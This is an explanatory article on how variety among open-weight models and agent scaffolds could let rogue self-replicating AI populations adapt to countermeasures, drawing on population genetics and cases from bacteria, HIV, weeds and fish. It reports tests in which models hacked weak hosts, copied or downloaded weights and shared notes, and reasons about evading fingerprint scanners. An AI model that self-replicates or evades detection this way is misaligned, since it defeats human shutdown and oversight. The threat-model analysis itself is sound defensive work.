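# Existing variety of open-weight models and agent scaffolds as a source of rapid adaptation in rogue AI populations

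## What would count as existing variation among rogue AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, browsing the web or moving files between machines. A rogue population is a group of agents that copy themselves and keep running without any human operator's permission. A population spread over many machines can't be shut down from a single point, so the people fighting it would have to rely on countermeasures, meaning any actions intended to disable, block or shrink it. How well a countermeasure works depends partly on how much the copies differ from one another. Biologists, who face the same problem with bacteria and weeds, distinguish standing variation (heritable differences present in a population before a new pressure arrives) from new mutation (a heritable change that arises after the pressure begins). Standing variation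 usually lets a population adapt faster because the useful variant already exists. AI developers have published many models and agent programs that anyone can download, and the concern is that this variety could help a rogue population adapt quickly in the same way.

In an invented case, ten thousand copies of one agent are running on hijacked servers, and 9,800 of them use the same model file. The other 200 descend from a copy that landed on a machine with too little memory, compressed its model to fit, and passed the smaller file on to its descendants. Security companies then distribute a scanner that recognises the original file by its digital fingerprint and deletes it. Compression changed the fingerprint, so the scanner misses the smaller file, and only ordinary clean-up removes those copies. If 99% of the full-size copies and 10% of the compressed ones disappear, 98 full-size and 180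 compressed copies remain. The compressed copies' share of the population rises from 2% to 65%.

The 98 full-size survivors matter less than their number suggests, because they survived by luck. Their machines were switched off that week, for example, and the next scan will hit their copies as hard as this one hit their siblings. The 180 compressed survivors pass on the smaller file that saved them. If no copy had compressed its model until the scan was under way, a later compression would have been a new mutation, and it would have had to happen before the last copy was gone. The smaller file is an advantage only against this scanner. If defenders had instead repaired the security hole that every copy uses to break into new machines, both full-size and compressed copies would have stopped spreading.

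Researchers have made AI agents copy themselves in tests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of three successive break-ins with one downloadable model, in which each copy launched the next. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports end-to-end replication in simplified tests at Anthropic. In the break-in tests, the researchers told the models to replicate and pointed them at deliberately weak targets, as Live Science noted in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. No self-sustaining population was publicly known outside tests by early December 2026, though one could have gone undetected.

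### What a copy inherits

An agent is built around a model, which consists of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set by training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, and run it without an account with the developer. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, run on servers that the company or its partners control, so an agent that uses one can lose access if its account is closed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype virus from the University of Toronto and three partner institutions that runs an open-weight model on the graphics processors of the machines it compromises.

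A base model is a trained model from which people derive others. They can fine-tune it (train it a little further on new data), merge it with a related model by combining the two sets of weights, or quantize it (store each number at lower precision to save memory). A model family is one developer's base model or series, together with everything derived from it. A model with $N$ parameters stored at $b$ bits each takes about $N \times b / 8$ bytes, so one with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits and 13.5 at 4 bits. That is roughly the difference between needing a data-centre processor and needing a good gaming card. Air and colleagues ran their largest Qwen model, with 122 billion parameters, on two 80-gigabyte processors. It would have needed 244 gigabytes at 16 bits, so those copies were presumably already quantized variants.

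A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. It is also called an "agent framework" or "harness". A model can work in many scaffolds, each of which can drive many models.

Whether differences in any of these parts help a population survive depends on natural selection, which has three requirements. Members of the population must differ, their offspring must inherit the differences, and the differences must affect how many working offspring they leave. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, checked these requirements on toy models of about a million parameters, each of which writes a short program that trains its successor. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies. The other 17 had copying errors, all of them fatal, because almost any change to a short program breaks it. Hintze then padded the program with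 comments, which a computer ignores when it runs the code. One error changed "ever" to "evs." inside a comment. The mutant survived, and all 20 of its offspring inherited the misspelling.

Standing variation often includes variants that had no effect, or were even slightly harmful, before a change in selection pressure made them useful. For example, a misspelt comment in an agent's code makes no difference until somebody writes a scanner that searches for the correct spelling, and then it can help the agent avoid detection.

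Hintze also points out that copying a weight file is heredity without variation. Because the copy is perfect, a lineage that begins with one file and only copies it cannot evolve. A population that begins with two files can still shift from one to the other when a countermeasure hits, as in the scanner case, but exact copying will never give it a third. A population's ability to adapt through its weights therefore depends almost entirely on which files it started with. The other layers of an agent behave differently.

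| Layer | What a copy receives | How two copies come to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The parameter file, bit for bit, or a fresh download of it | Their lineages began with different models, or someone fine-tuned or merged one |
| Precision and runtime | The file at a given precision, plus a program that can run it | A smaller machine forces more compression; other hardware needs other software |
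| Scaffold | The agent program and its settings | Their lineages began with different frameworks, or an agent edited the code |
| Instruction and memory files | The prompt, notes and logs | Any agent can rewrite them as it works |

Heredity can fail even at the first layer. Air and colleagues also tested closed models, which cannot copy their own weights because they have no access to them. They had Claude Opus 4.6 break into a target and install a Qwen model there, so the "offspring" was a different model from the "parent" and had only Qwen's own skill at breaking in. Critics of the Anthropic experiments raise a similar objection, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). They say that the controlling model ran elsewhere while the test spread copies of something smaller. This matters for variation because a trait of the controlling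 model cannot spread through a population that does not inherit that model.

The runtime, the program that loads the weights and computes with them, is only partly inherited. Zhou and Freeman found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware by working out a new installation for each. Two copies may therefore run different software only because they are on different machines, and their offspring will run whatever the next machine requires. A plant stunted by poor soil produces normal seedlings in good soil, so biologists do not count the stunting as heritable. Likewise, a runtime should count as standing variation only if copies carry it with them. Rebuilding the runtime to suit each host is flexibility, which may well help an agent survive.

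An agent can, by contrast, change its instruction and memory files in minutes and pass the change on at once. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *Claude团队又搞事*, reports that debugging notes handed from one generation to the next raised the rate of successful installation in the Anthropic study from 45% to as much as 84%. Biological inheritance mostly does not work like this. Hintze uses the word "Lamarckian", after the naturalist who thought that organisms pass on what they acquire in life, for a lineage that copies its weights and then fine-tunes the copy. The Anthropic study did not test such a lineage, but passing on notes has a similar effect and takes far fewer resources. New mutations in this layer also quickly become standing variation, so a note an agent wrote last week about dodging one scan is already part of the population's standing variation when the next scan comes tomorrow.

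The number of possible variants grows quickly because the layers combine. Ten models, four precisions and five scaffolds give 200 possible combinations. However, these use only ten sets of original weights, and a countermeasure that exploits a weakness in one scaffold would affect 40 of the 200 at once. The number of combinations is therefore a poor measure of useful variety.

### Where the variety can lie

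If a variant would survive the scanner, it may already be running in some of the rogue copies, it may be posted on a public website, or a developer may still be training it. These situations have quite different consequences, but they are easy to confuse in a sentence like "there are thousands of models out there".

In the strict biological sense, standing variation includes only differences among the running agents. The 200 compressed copies did not need to do anything when the scan came. A rogue population's history would determine how much of this variation it has. One escaped agent that copies itself exactly produces ten thousand identical targets. A population that grew from many separate releases, by people who each chose their own model and scaffold, would vary from the start.

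The public store, meaning all the models and scaffolds that anyone can download, lies outside the population. Its variants existed before the countermeasure, so they don't have to be invented, but an agent has to fetch one and get it working while the countermeasure is in progress. The nearest biological term is probably migration, where useful genes arrive from a neighbouring population, though it fits only loosely because a model doesn't arrive unless an agent fetches it. There is some direct evidence that agents can use the store. In most of the successful runs by Air and colleagues, the agent copied weights from the machine it was on, but in a smaller share it downloaded them, without being prompted, from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The agents that did this downloaded the same model they would otherwise have copied, so the runs don't show whether an agent facing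 a countermeasure would choose a different model, or one that the countermeasure doesn't affect.

Unreleased models can help a rogue population only once developers release them, and the population does not control when that happens. They resemble new mutations in that the population has to wait for them, although engineers design models and most mutations are accidents. A single release can matter a good deal. Air and colleagues got no working replicas in 25 attempts with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but four in 31 attempts with its successor, which has the same number of parameters. A population that could not have used the older model to replicate might be able to use the newer one a few months later, if it survived that long.

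A file can move from a developer's servers to the public store to a rogue agent's disk within a few weeks, so its classification depends on where it was when the countermeasure arrived.

### What would have to be true

The variety of open-weight models and agent scaffolds would rescue a rogue population from a given countermeasure only if four conditions all held. No study has measured all four at once.

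1. **Distinct variants exist.** Many of the files in the public store are relatives, or the same model saved at another precision. What matters is how many differ in a respect that some countermeasure would act on.

2. **They are viable.** A viable variant is a combination of model, quantization and scaffold that can keep itself running and make working copies. Black, Stickland and colleagues, who built the RepliBench tests, break this into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of wherever they are stored, replicating onto new computers, and persisting there for long periods. Most experiments cover less than that. Air and colleagues counted a run as a success once the new copy answered requests, and they stopped their longest chain after three hops, so their results bear on copying much more than on persistence.

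3. **The population holds them or can get them in time.** "In time" means before the countermeasure has removed the agents that would do the fetching. A variant that no running copy holds and no running copy can reach is of no use, however good it is.

4. **They do not all fail together.** Different variants can share a weakness. Two models from rival developers may run in the same scaffold, break in through the same security hole, or pay for computing through the same kind of account, and a countermeasure aimed at the shared part would stop both. Correlated failure is the tendency of different variants to fall to the same countermeasure more often than they would if their chances were independent, and when it is strong, a population with fifty variants may be hardly safer than a population with one.

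## Why can existing variation make adaptation faster than new mutation?

In *Adaptation from standing genetic variation*, Barrett and Schluter (2008) gave two reasons why a population should usually adapt faster from standing variation than from new mutation. The useful variant is available at once, and it usually starts at a higher frequency, so many members carry it instead of one. They also pointed out that selection may already have tested an existing variant in an earlier environment or in another part of the species' range.

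Population geneticists can quantify both advantages, which are very large when a population already holds many copies of the right variant. However, the same mathematics implies that a population with few useful new mutations will usually have few useful existing variants too.

### Waiting for a mutation

Suppose a population has $N$ individuals, each with one parent and one copy of every gene, as in bacteria. Let $u$ be the chance that an offspring carries a particular useful mutation that its parent lacked. The population produces $Nu$ new mutants per generation on average. A mutant leaves on average $1+s$ times as many offspring as an ordinary member, where $s$ is the mutation's advantage.

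Most useful mutations vanish anyway, because a single carrier can easily die without offspring. Pennings (2007), in *Models of adaptation and speciation*, works through a case in which every individual has either no offspring or two. Ordinary members have two offspring half the time, and a mutant with a 10% advantage has two offspring 55% of the time. Call $L$ the chance that the mutation eventually disappears. Either the first carrier has no offspring, or it has two and both of their lines die out, which gives

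$$L = 0.45 + 0.55L^2.$$

The solution is about 0.82, so the mutation becomes established, meaning common enough that it is unlikely to be lost by chance, only 18% of the time. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane's 1927 approximation, $2s$, gives 20%. It assumes that offspring numbers vary about as much as they would if each offspring had a randomly chosen parent. If a few individuals have four offspring and most have none, a mutation with a 10% advantage becomes established only 6% of the time.

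A mutation that will become established therefore arises with a probability of about $Nu \times 2s$ in each generation, and the average wait for one is

$$T = \frac{1}{2Nus}.$$

With $N = 100{,}000$, $u = 10^{-8}$ and $s = 0.05$, a new mutant appears about once every thousand generations and has a one in ten chance of becoming established, so the average wait for an established mutant is 10,000 generations. That is about seven months for bacteria that divide every half hour, and ten thousand years for an annual weed. About one population in ten would have an established mutant within 1,050 generations, and more than a third would still lack one after 10,000.

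### Starting with a hundred copies

Now suppose that 100 of the 100,000 members already carry the variant when the environment changes. Each copy fails to become established with probability $1-2s$. The chance that all $n$ copies fail is $(1-2s)^n$, which is close to $e^{-2sn}$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$P = 1 - e^{-2sn}.$$

With 100 copies and a 5% advantage, the chance of success is $1 - e^{-10}$, or 0.99995, and there is no wait for a new mutation. Thirty copies would be enough for a 95% chance.

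Starting at a higher frequency also shortens the time the variant needs to spread, but by much less. Selection raises the frequency $p$ of a variant by about $sp(1-p)$ per generation, so the 100 copies would grow to half of the population in about 138 generations. A single copy growing at the same average rate would need about 230. A successful new mutation is somewhat faster than that, because the mutations that survive are mostly those that happened to multiply quickly at the start. Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, follow the biologist John Maynard Smith in treating such a mutation as if it had begun with $1/(2s)$ copies, which here means ten copies and about 184 generations. Starting with 100 copies therefore saves around 50 generations of spreading, compared with the 10,000 generations of waiting.

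Variants with a weak advantage gain the most from starting in many copies. With $s = 0.005$, a single new mutant has about a 1% chance of becoming established, but with 100 existing copies, the chance that at least one becomes established is 63%. Pennings compares the early losses to a sieve that mostly lets through mutations with large effects. Starting with many copies makes these losses less likely to eliminate a variant, so a population can adapt through small improvements that would almost always vanish if each began as a single copy.

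### Why there may be no copies to start with

The 100 copies were an assumption, and for this population a very generous one. A variant that is useful now may well have been harmful before, or it would already have been common. Suppose that it used to reduce its carriers' offspring by a fraction $s_d$. In each generation, mutation adds $Nu$ copies and selection removes about $s_d n$ of the $n$ copies present. The number settles where the two are equal:

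$$n = \frac{Nu}{s_d}.$$

If the mutation used to reduce fitness by 1%, that comes to 0.1 copies, a thousandth of what the example assumed. Mutations are scarce when $Nu$ is low, which makes the wait long and also keeps the stock small. Selection takes about $1/s_d$ generations to remove a harmful mutation, so the stock amounts to the mutants that arose in the last 100 generations. These don't help much in a population that has to wait 10,000 generations for a successful mutation.

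An average of 0.1 copies is also misleading, since no population holds a tenth of a copy. Nearly always it holds none, and occasionally it holds a small family of carriers descended from one recent mutant. Hermisson and Pennings (2005), in *Soft sweeps*, allowed for this by averaging the chance of success over all the frequencies that the variant might have had when the environment changed. For a formerly harmful variant, those frequencies roughly follow a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with most of its weight near zero and a long tail. Averaging $1 - e^{-2sn}$ over that curve gives a short formula, which Pennings reproduces in the thesis:

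$$P = 1 - e^{-\Theta \ln(1+R)}.$$

$\Theta$ measures the supply of mutations and is about twice the number of new mutants per generation. In organisms with two copies of each gene, such as flies and humans, $\Theta = 4N_e u$, where $u$ is the mutation rate and $N_e$ is the effective population size (the size of an idealised population in which chance would have the same effect). In organisms with one copy, the counterpart is $2Nu$.

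$R$ compares the variant's present benefit with the forces that kept it rare:

$$R = \frac{2h\alpha_b}{2h'\alpha_d + 1}.$$

Here $\alpha_b = 2N_e s_b$ and $\alpha_d = 2N_e s_d$ are the variant's present benefit and former disadvantage, each scaled by population size. $h$ and $h'$ are the fractions of those effects seen in an individual with one copy of the variant instead of two. The 1 in the denominator accounts for random changes in frequency, which limit the number of copies even if the variant was not harmful before.

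| Supply of mutations | $R = 10$ | $R = 100$ | $R = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\Theta = 0.01$ (a new mutant every 200 generations) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| $\Theta = 0.1$ (every 20 generations) | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| $\Theta = 1$ (every 2 generations) | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

The chance depends far more on the supply of mutations than on the size of the benefit. Starting from the middle of the table, a tenfold increase in $R$ raises the chance from 0.37 to 0.50, while a tenfold increase in $\Theta$ raises it to 0.99. Hermisson and Pennings checked the formula against at least 12,000 simulated populations per setting, with $\Theta$ between 0.004 and 0.4. The derivation assumes that $\Theta$ is below 1, so the bottom row is at the edge of the formula's range.

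In the running example, where the variant was formerly at a 1% disadvantage, $\Theta$ is 0.002 and $R$ is about 5, so the chance of adapting from existing copies is about 0.4%. More than 99% of such populations would have no copies when the environment changed. The remaining 0.8% would have about 13 copies on average, and in those populations the variant would have a nearly even chance of taking over. Calculating from the average of 0.1 copies per population would give 1%, which is almost three times too high.

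In the same model, new mutations become as likely as the existing stock to produce adaptation after $\ln(1+R)/(hs_b)$ generations, regardless of the mutation rate. In the running example, this takes about 36 generations, whereas a successful variant needs roughly 390 to spread through the whole population. The chance that a suitable new mutation arises during those 390 generations is nearly 4%, ten times the chance of adapting from the stock. So a stock maintained by the population's own mutations adds little if the population has plenty of time.

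In the model, adaptation came mostly from existing variation in two situations. The first was when a variant had been only slightly harmful and became only slightly beneficial. The second was when mutations were plentiful and the benefit was large, so a copy of the useful variant was almost always present already and usually took over before a new mutation could.

### Whether one copy takes over or several

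How much other variety survives depends on how many of the original copies leave descendants. Messer and Petrov, in *Population genomics of rapid adaptation by soft selective sweeps*, call a sweep hard if all carriers of the successful variant trace back to a single copy that lived after the new pressure began. They call it soft if the carriers' common ancestor is older than the pressure, so that several separate lines of descent have survived the pressure.

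When a successful mutation spreads, the neighbouring genes spread with it because descendants inherit them together. A hard sweep therefore leaves the population nearly uniform in that part of the genome, and the population loses some of the variation that might have helped against the next pressure. A soft sweep preserves more variation, especially if the same useful mutation arose independently in unrelated members. In the earlier scanner case, the 180 compressed copies that survived all descended from one agent that had compressed its model. If that agent had a faulty setting in its scaffold, most of the 180 would probably have it too. If ten agents with different scaffolds had compressed their models separately, more of the scaffolds would have survived.

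Soft sweeps are likely when the next useful mutation arrives before the previous one has finished spreading. In the running example, a successful mutation arrives every 10,000 generations and spreads in under 400, so sweeps from new mutations would nearly always be hard. According to Pennings, sweeps from several independent mutations become more common than sweeps from one copy once $\Theta$ exceeds about 0.1. This holds whether the mutations arose before or after the environment changed, so finding a soft sweep does not prove that a population used existing variation. Researchers disagree about how common soft sweeps are in nature, and *On the unfounded enthusiasm for soft selective sweeps II* (Harris, Sackman and Jensen, 2018) argues that three recent studies were prone to very high false-positive rates.

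### When the population is shrinking

The calculations so far assumed a constant population size. An effective countermeasure shrinks the population, which limits the time available for a rescuing mutation to appear. Biologists call it evolutionary rescue when a declining population adapts in time to avoid extinction. *Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation* (Orr and Unckless, 2008) models a population of $N_0$ members that shrinks by a fraction $r$ each generation. Carriers of the rescuing variant have an advantage $s$ over the others, so their numbers grow at a rate of about $s-r$ per generation. The variant can save the population only if $s$ is larger than $r$.

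A shrinking population also produces fewer mutants in each generation. Over the whole decline the total is

$$N_0u + N_0u(1-r) + N_0u(1-r)^2 + \dots = \frac{N_0u}{r}.$$

Each of these mutants becomes established with a probability of about $2(s-r)$, so the chance that a new mutation rescues the population is

$$P_{new} = 1 - e^{-2N_0u(s-r)/r}.$$

This is a ceiling, because the supply of mutants dries up as the population dies. For variants that already existed and used to be harmful, the chance is

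$$P_{old} = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{s-r}{s_d}\right)^{-2N_0u}.$$

The table gives their results for a population of 10,000 with $u = 10^{-6}$ and an advantage of 3%. The harmful variants had a disadvantage of 1% before they became beneficial.

| Source of the rescuing variant | Population shrinks by 1% per generation | Population shrinks by 2% per generation |
|---|---|---|
| New mutation | 3.9% | 1.0% |
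| Existing variant, formerly harmful | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| Existing variant, formerly neutral | 10.5% | 9.3% |

Most of these populations die out, whether they depend on new mutations or existing variants. The faster decline cuts the chance of rescue by a new mutation by about three-quarters, but the chance of rescue by a formerly neutral variant by only about a tenth, so existing variation matters relatively more when a population declines faster.

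Orr and Unckless later derived a simple rule for whether existing copies of a variant or new mutations are more likely to rescue a population. A variant that starts at frequency $p_0$ has $N_0p_0$ existing copies, and mutation supplies $N_0u/r$ new ones, so existing copies are the more likely source of rescue when $p_0 > u/r$. If past selection determined the starting frequency, this condition becomes $s_d < r$. The rule is only rough for formerly harmful variants because it uses the average number of existing copies. In the 1% column of the table, the variant's former disadvantage equals the rate of decline, so the rule predicts a tie, but new mutation is nearly twice as likely to rescue the population.

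A severe countermeasure makes the difference much starker. Suppose the countermeasure halves a population of 100,000 every generation, while an unaffected variant grows by 5% per generation. Ordinary members would be gone after about 17 generations. With $u = 10^{-8}$, the expected number of new mutants over the whole decline is 0.002, and each has a one in ten chance of establishing itself, so the chance of rescue is one in 5,000. If 100 copies of the variant already existed, the chance would again be 0.99995. This chance depends on the number of copies rather than their share of the population, so 100 copies among ten million would have the same prospects.

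A population can shrink for a long time before it recovers. In one case that Orr and Unckless simulated, a population of 10,000 declines by 1% per generation and contains a single copy of a variant with a 2% advantage. By their formulas, if that copy survives, the population shrinks for about 265 generations on average, to around 1,400 members, before it starts to grow. An observer who only counted members would see an 86% fall and could easily conclude that the pressure was working.

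Harsher pressure does not always make rescue less likely. Uecker, Osmond and colleagues point out in *Modeling evolutionary rescue* that it leaves less time for a rescuing mutant to appear but also removes competitors, which can help a mutant spread once it appears. When Orr and Unckless simulated populations in which crowding slowed growth, fewer survived than in the basic model, because most rescuing mutations arise early, while the population is still large and crowded.

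### When the environment keeps changing

A population that survives one change may have used up the variants it would need for the next. In a typical model of a steadily changing environment, survival depends on a trait that many genes influence, such as body size, and the best value for that trait keeps shifting. At first the population adapts almost entirely through existing variants. Each of these eventually spreads to every member or disappears, after which it no longer provides a difference for selection to act on. New mutations contribute more over time, and once they account for half of the total adaptation so far, nearly all further adaptation comes from them. Without new mutations, the population can follow the shifting best value only so far before it dies out.

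Slow change can be worse than fast change for a population that relies on existing variation. *Slower environmental change hinders adaptation from standing genetic variation* describes one reason. The variants that would do best in extreme conditions may vanish by chance before those conditions arrive, especially if they are a handicap in the milder conditions that come first. Faster change lets selection favour them while they are still present. Beyond a certain speed, however, the population dies out before any variant can spread.

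Countermeasures would probably come as separate, abrupt changes instead of a steady drift, but they could use up existing variation in a similar way. As an invented example, suppose that a population contains 50 distinct types and that each new countermeasure eliminates four in five of them, independently of the last. On average, ten types survive the first countermeasure, two survive the second, and fewer than one survives the third. The survivors may multiply back to full numbers between countermeasures, but this only produces more copies of the same types. New types have to come from mutation or from outside the population.

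### A stock that other people fill

Barrett and Schluter mention that migration from populations living in different conditions can keep a variant more common than mutation alone would. If one carrier of the useful variant arrived in each generation of the running example, the average wait would fall from 10,000 generations to 10, because migration would supply a thousand times as many carriers as mutation does.

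The public store of models and scaffolds could supply a rogue population in a similar way, although this is an analogy and nobody has measured such a flow. Companies release models to attract customers, researchers release them so that others can check their work, and hobbyists compress them to fit on gaming graphics cards. How much these people upload does not depend on how many rogue agents exist or how often those agents produce a useful change. Ten rogue agents that can only copy their files exactly would therefore have the same public store available as ten million would, whereas in the formula $n = Nu/s_d$ a small population with a low mutation rate has a small stock.

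The same independence makes the store a less reliable source of good variants. In nature, selection keeps removing variants that reproduce badly, so the common ones tend to reproduce well enough. By contrast, a model that would be useless to a rogue agent can stay on a website for years. Its users may have tested it thoroughly on tasks such as writing code or answering questions, but skill at those tasks may not help an agent survive a countermeasure.

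Hermisson and Pennings's formula assumes that mutation, selection and chance have brought the stock into balance, so it can't estimate how much useful variety people have put in the store. The simpler formula, $1 - e^{-2sn}$, holds however the copies got into the population, as Orr and Unckless note of their version. But it assumes that the copies succeed or fail independently, and $n$ includes only copies running in the population, not files in the public store.

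## What do bacteria, viruses, weeds and fish show about existing variation?

When a population survives a drug or a poison, the survivors look the same whether they became resistant before the exposure or after it. Biologists therefore need other evidence of when the resistance arose to test whether it came from standing variation. They have found such evidence, with varying certainty, for bacteria, HIV, a weed of cereal fields and a small fish.

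### Bacteria that had never met the virus

A virus that attacks *Escherichia coli* kills nearly every cell in a dish, but a few resistant colonies often grow back. In the early 1940s, biologists disagreed about whether contact with the virus made a few cells resistant or those cells were already resistant. Nobody could test a cell for resistance without exposing it to the virus, so Luria and Delbrück looked at how the number of survivors varied between cultures (*Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, 1943).

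If contact with the virus causes resistance, every cell has the same small chance $p$ of becoming resistant, whatever its ancestry. A culture of $N$ cells then has $Np$ survivors on average, with a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of $Np(1-p)$. Because $p$ is tiny, the variance should nearly equal the mean.

If resistance instead arises by mutation while the culture is growing, the number of resistant cells depends heavily on when the mutation occurs. A mutant that appears two doublings before the end leaves four resistant cells, while one that appears eight doublings before the end leaves 256. Early mutations are rare because the culture is still small. Most cultures should therefore contain few or no resistant cells, while an occasional "jackpot" culture contains very many, and the variance should be far larger than the mean.

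Luria started each culture with 50 to 500 cells, few enough that a resistant one was unlikely to be among them. After the bacteria had multiplied, he spread them on plates coated with virus. Ten samples from a single culture gave a mean of 16.7 resistant colonies and a variance of 15, so the counting method added no extra scatter. Samples from 20 separate cultures gave a mean of 11.35 and a variance of 694. One culture produced 107 colonies and 11 produced none.

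In another experiment, Luria plated 87 cultures whole, and 29 had no resistant cells. If mutations occur at random, with an average of $m$ per culture, a fraction $e^{-m}$ of cultures should have none, so $m$ was about 1.1 in cultures of roughly 240 million cells. The 29 cultures without resistant cells would have died out, although they were the same strain and size as the ones that survived.

Lederberg and Lederberg (1952), in *Replica Plating and Indirect Selection of Bacterial Mutants*, found more direct evidence by pressing velvet onto a plate where bacteria had grown without any virus, and then onto several virus-coated plates. Each of these plates received cells in the same arrangement. At least half of the resistant colonies, and often nearly all, appeared at matching positions on the different plates. Contact with the virus was very unlikely to have caused resistance at the same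 spots each time, so families of resistant cells must already have been growing at those spots on the original plate.

The Lederbergs then took cells from those spots on the original plate, grew them and repeated the procedure. Each round raised the proportion of resistant cells about a hundredfold. After about four rounds they had pure resistant strains whose ancestors had never touched the virus, and the strains stayed resistant through another 100 generations without it. The method also produced strains resistant to the antibiotic streptomycin, though it took six rounds because that mutation is much rarer.

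These experiments prove that resistance can precede exposure, not that it always does. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, point out that Luria's strain lacked a working CRISPR-Cas system. About half of bacteria have such a system, which can store a fragment of an attacking virus's DNA and pass the resulting immunity to offspring. Some of their heritable resistance therefore arises after exposure. *Gene amplification mutations originate prior to selective stress in Acinetobacter baylyi* uses both of the older methods to study a case where starvation might have caused the mutations, and again finds that the mutations came before the stress.

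### HIV and the first year of treatment

People with HIV usually take three drugs at once. If resistant viruses are present when treatment starts, they should cause failures early on, whereas new mutations should cause failures at a fairly steady rate throughout treatment. Pennings (2012), in *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV*, looked for this pattern in published patient data. Doctors detected resistance in 9.5% of patients in the first year, but in only 3.7% per year in the second and third years. Pennings attributed the difference, about 6% of patients, to variants that existed before treatment. At 3.7% per year, new mutations take about a year and a half to cause resistance in as many patients as those variants did.

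The same drop would appear if treatment failed first in patients who skip pills. A large Canadian study provides some evidence against that explanation, because the first-year excess was clearest among the patients who took their pills most reliably.

Nevirapine provides a cleaner test. Women in poorer countries often received a single dose during labour to protect the baby from HIV. One dose lasts for only a few generations of the virus, so new mutations have little time to arise. Pennings combined 23 studies that tested the mothers for nevirapine resistance six to eight weeks later.

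| Treatment | Women tested | With resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Nevirapine alone | 952 | 39% |
| Zidovudine in late pregnancy, then nevirapine | 888 | 22% |
| Nevirapine with two more drugs during and after labour | 372 | 7.8% |
| Zidovudine, then nevirapine with two more drugs | 292 | 0% |

Zidovudine shrinks the virus population before nevirapine is given, which leaves fewer resistant copies for nevirapine to favour. The two extra drugs slow the growth of the resistant viruses. In Pennings's model, a nevirapine-resistant virus leaves about 1.5 successors on average under nevirapine alone, but barely more than one when the other drugs are present, so most resistant lines die out by chance. The true rate for the last row is probably above zero, since the model predicts about 4% and most of the 292 women came from one trial whose participants had unusually low levels of virus.

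Researchers have also looked for drug-resistant HIV in patients before treatment, with mixed results. *Low-Frequency NNRTI-Resistant HIV-1 Variants and Relationship to Mutational Load in Antiretroviral-Naïve Subjects* reports that the risk of treatment failure rises with the frequency of certain rare variants and the number of copies. But *Prevalence and Impact of Minority Variant Drug Resistance Mutations* reports resistance mutations in 27% of a group of recently infected men, and the rare variants did not affect how well treatment worked. In *Emergent HIV-1 Drug Resistance Mutations Were Not Present at Low-Frequency at Baseline*, Porter, Daeumer and colleagues (2015) sequenced viruses from before treatment and did not find the mutations that later emerged.

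These negative results are weaker evidence against existing variation than they seem. Most patients with a few resistant viruses should respond well to treatment, because a few copies usually die out. Tests can also miss rare variants. Pennings's estimates imply that resistant viruses make up about 0.1% of the population before treatment, and sequencing at the time often couldn't distinguish variants rarer than about 1% from sequencing errors. Still, the results of Porter and colleagues fit new mutations just as well as undetected old ones.

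### Weeds that were resistant before herbicides

Blackgrass costs farmers in England an estimated £0.4 billion a year because it has become resistant to the herbicides they use. Some of these herbicides block the enzyme ACCase, and a single change in the gene for that enzyme can protect the plant. *Standing genetic variation fuels rapid evolution of herbicide resistance in blackgrass* (Kersten, Chang and colleagues, 2023) studied 47 populations from nine European countries and sequenced the whole gene in 1,046 plants. It found known resistance mutations in 27 populations. In 23 of these, at least two versions of the gene carried such a mutation, and one field had ten such versions with independent origins.

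So much variety would be surprising if every mutation had appeared after spraying began, because new mutations of this kind are rare and only about 30 generations had passed. Kersten and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations of 42,000 plants, sprayed once per generation, in which resistant plants were 20 times as likely to survive as the others. Existing mutations provided resistance in 25.5% of the runs, while new mutations provided it in 4.2% of runs that began without any resistant plants.

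Even the simulations with existing mutations produced less variety than the real fields. Only 41 runs ended with two or more independent mutations, and none ended with more than four. Kersten and colleagues concluded that real populations were probably larger than their genetic estimates suggested. Some of the variety could also have arrived from neighbouring fields in seed or pollen. Of the 62 resistant versions of the gene, 20 occurred in more than one population. Measuring how much had spread between fields would require longer stretches of DNA. *Multiple Origins or Widespread Gene Flow in Agricultural Fields?* (Ribeiro, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) examines this question in 49 populations of downy brome, another weedy grass.

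Dried plants in museum collections can show, without simulations, whether resistance mutations existed before herbicides. Délye, Deulvot and Chauvel (2013), in *DNA Analysis of Herbarium Specimens of the Grass Weed Alopecurus myosuroides*, obtained usable DNA from 685 blackgrass specimens collected between 1788 and 1975, before companies sold any herbicide of this type. One plant from 1888 carried a resistance mutation. This shows that the mutation already existed, but one plant is weak evidence of how common it was. Even if the specimens were a random sample, one plant in 685 would be compatible with a true frequency anywhere from about 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 120.

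### Fish that draw on a stock in the sea

Marine threespine stickleback have colonised lakes and streams many times, and the freshwater fish repeatedly evolve similar features, such as fewer armour plates. *A Few Stickleback Suffice for the Transport of Alleles to New Lakes* describes a natural experiment on Middleton Island in Alaska, where the 1964 earthquake raised the land and created new ponds. Marine stickleback colonised the ponds and evolved the freshwater form in less than 50 years.

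Stickleback DNA shows that the fish did not need new mutations to adapt to freshwater. *Variable jackpot individuals provide most alleles for repeated, rapid adaptation to freshwater* notes that they reuse variants at more than 300 places in the genome. Most of these variants are probably more than a million years old. *Ancient genomic variation underlies repeated ecological adaptation in young stickleback populations* (Nelson and Cresko, 2018) compared fish from two isolated ponds and found that natural selection had favoured the same stretches of DNA in both. The copies were identical because the fish had inherited them from a common ancestor. Separate new mutations would have left different DNA around the useful change.

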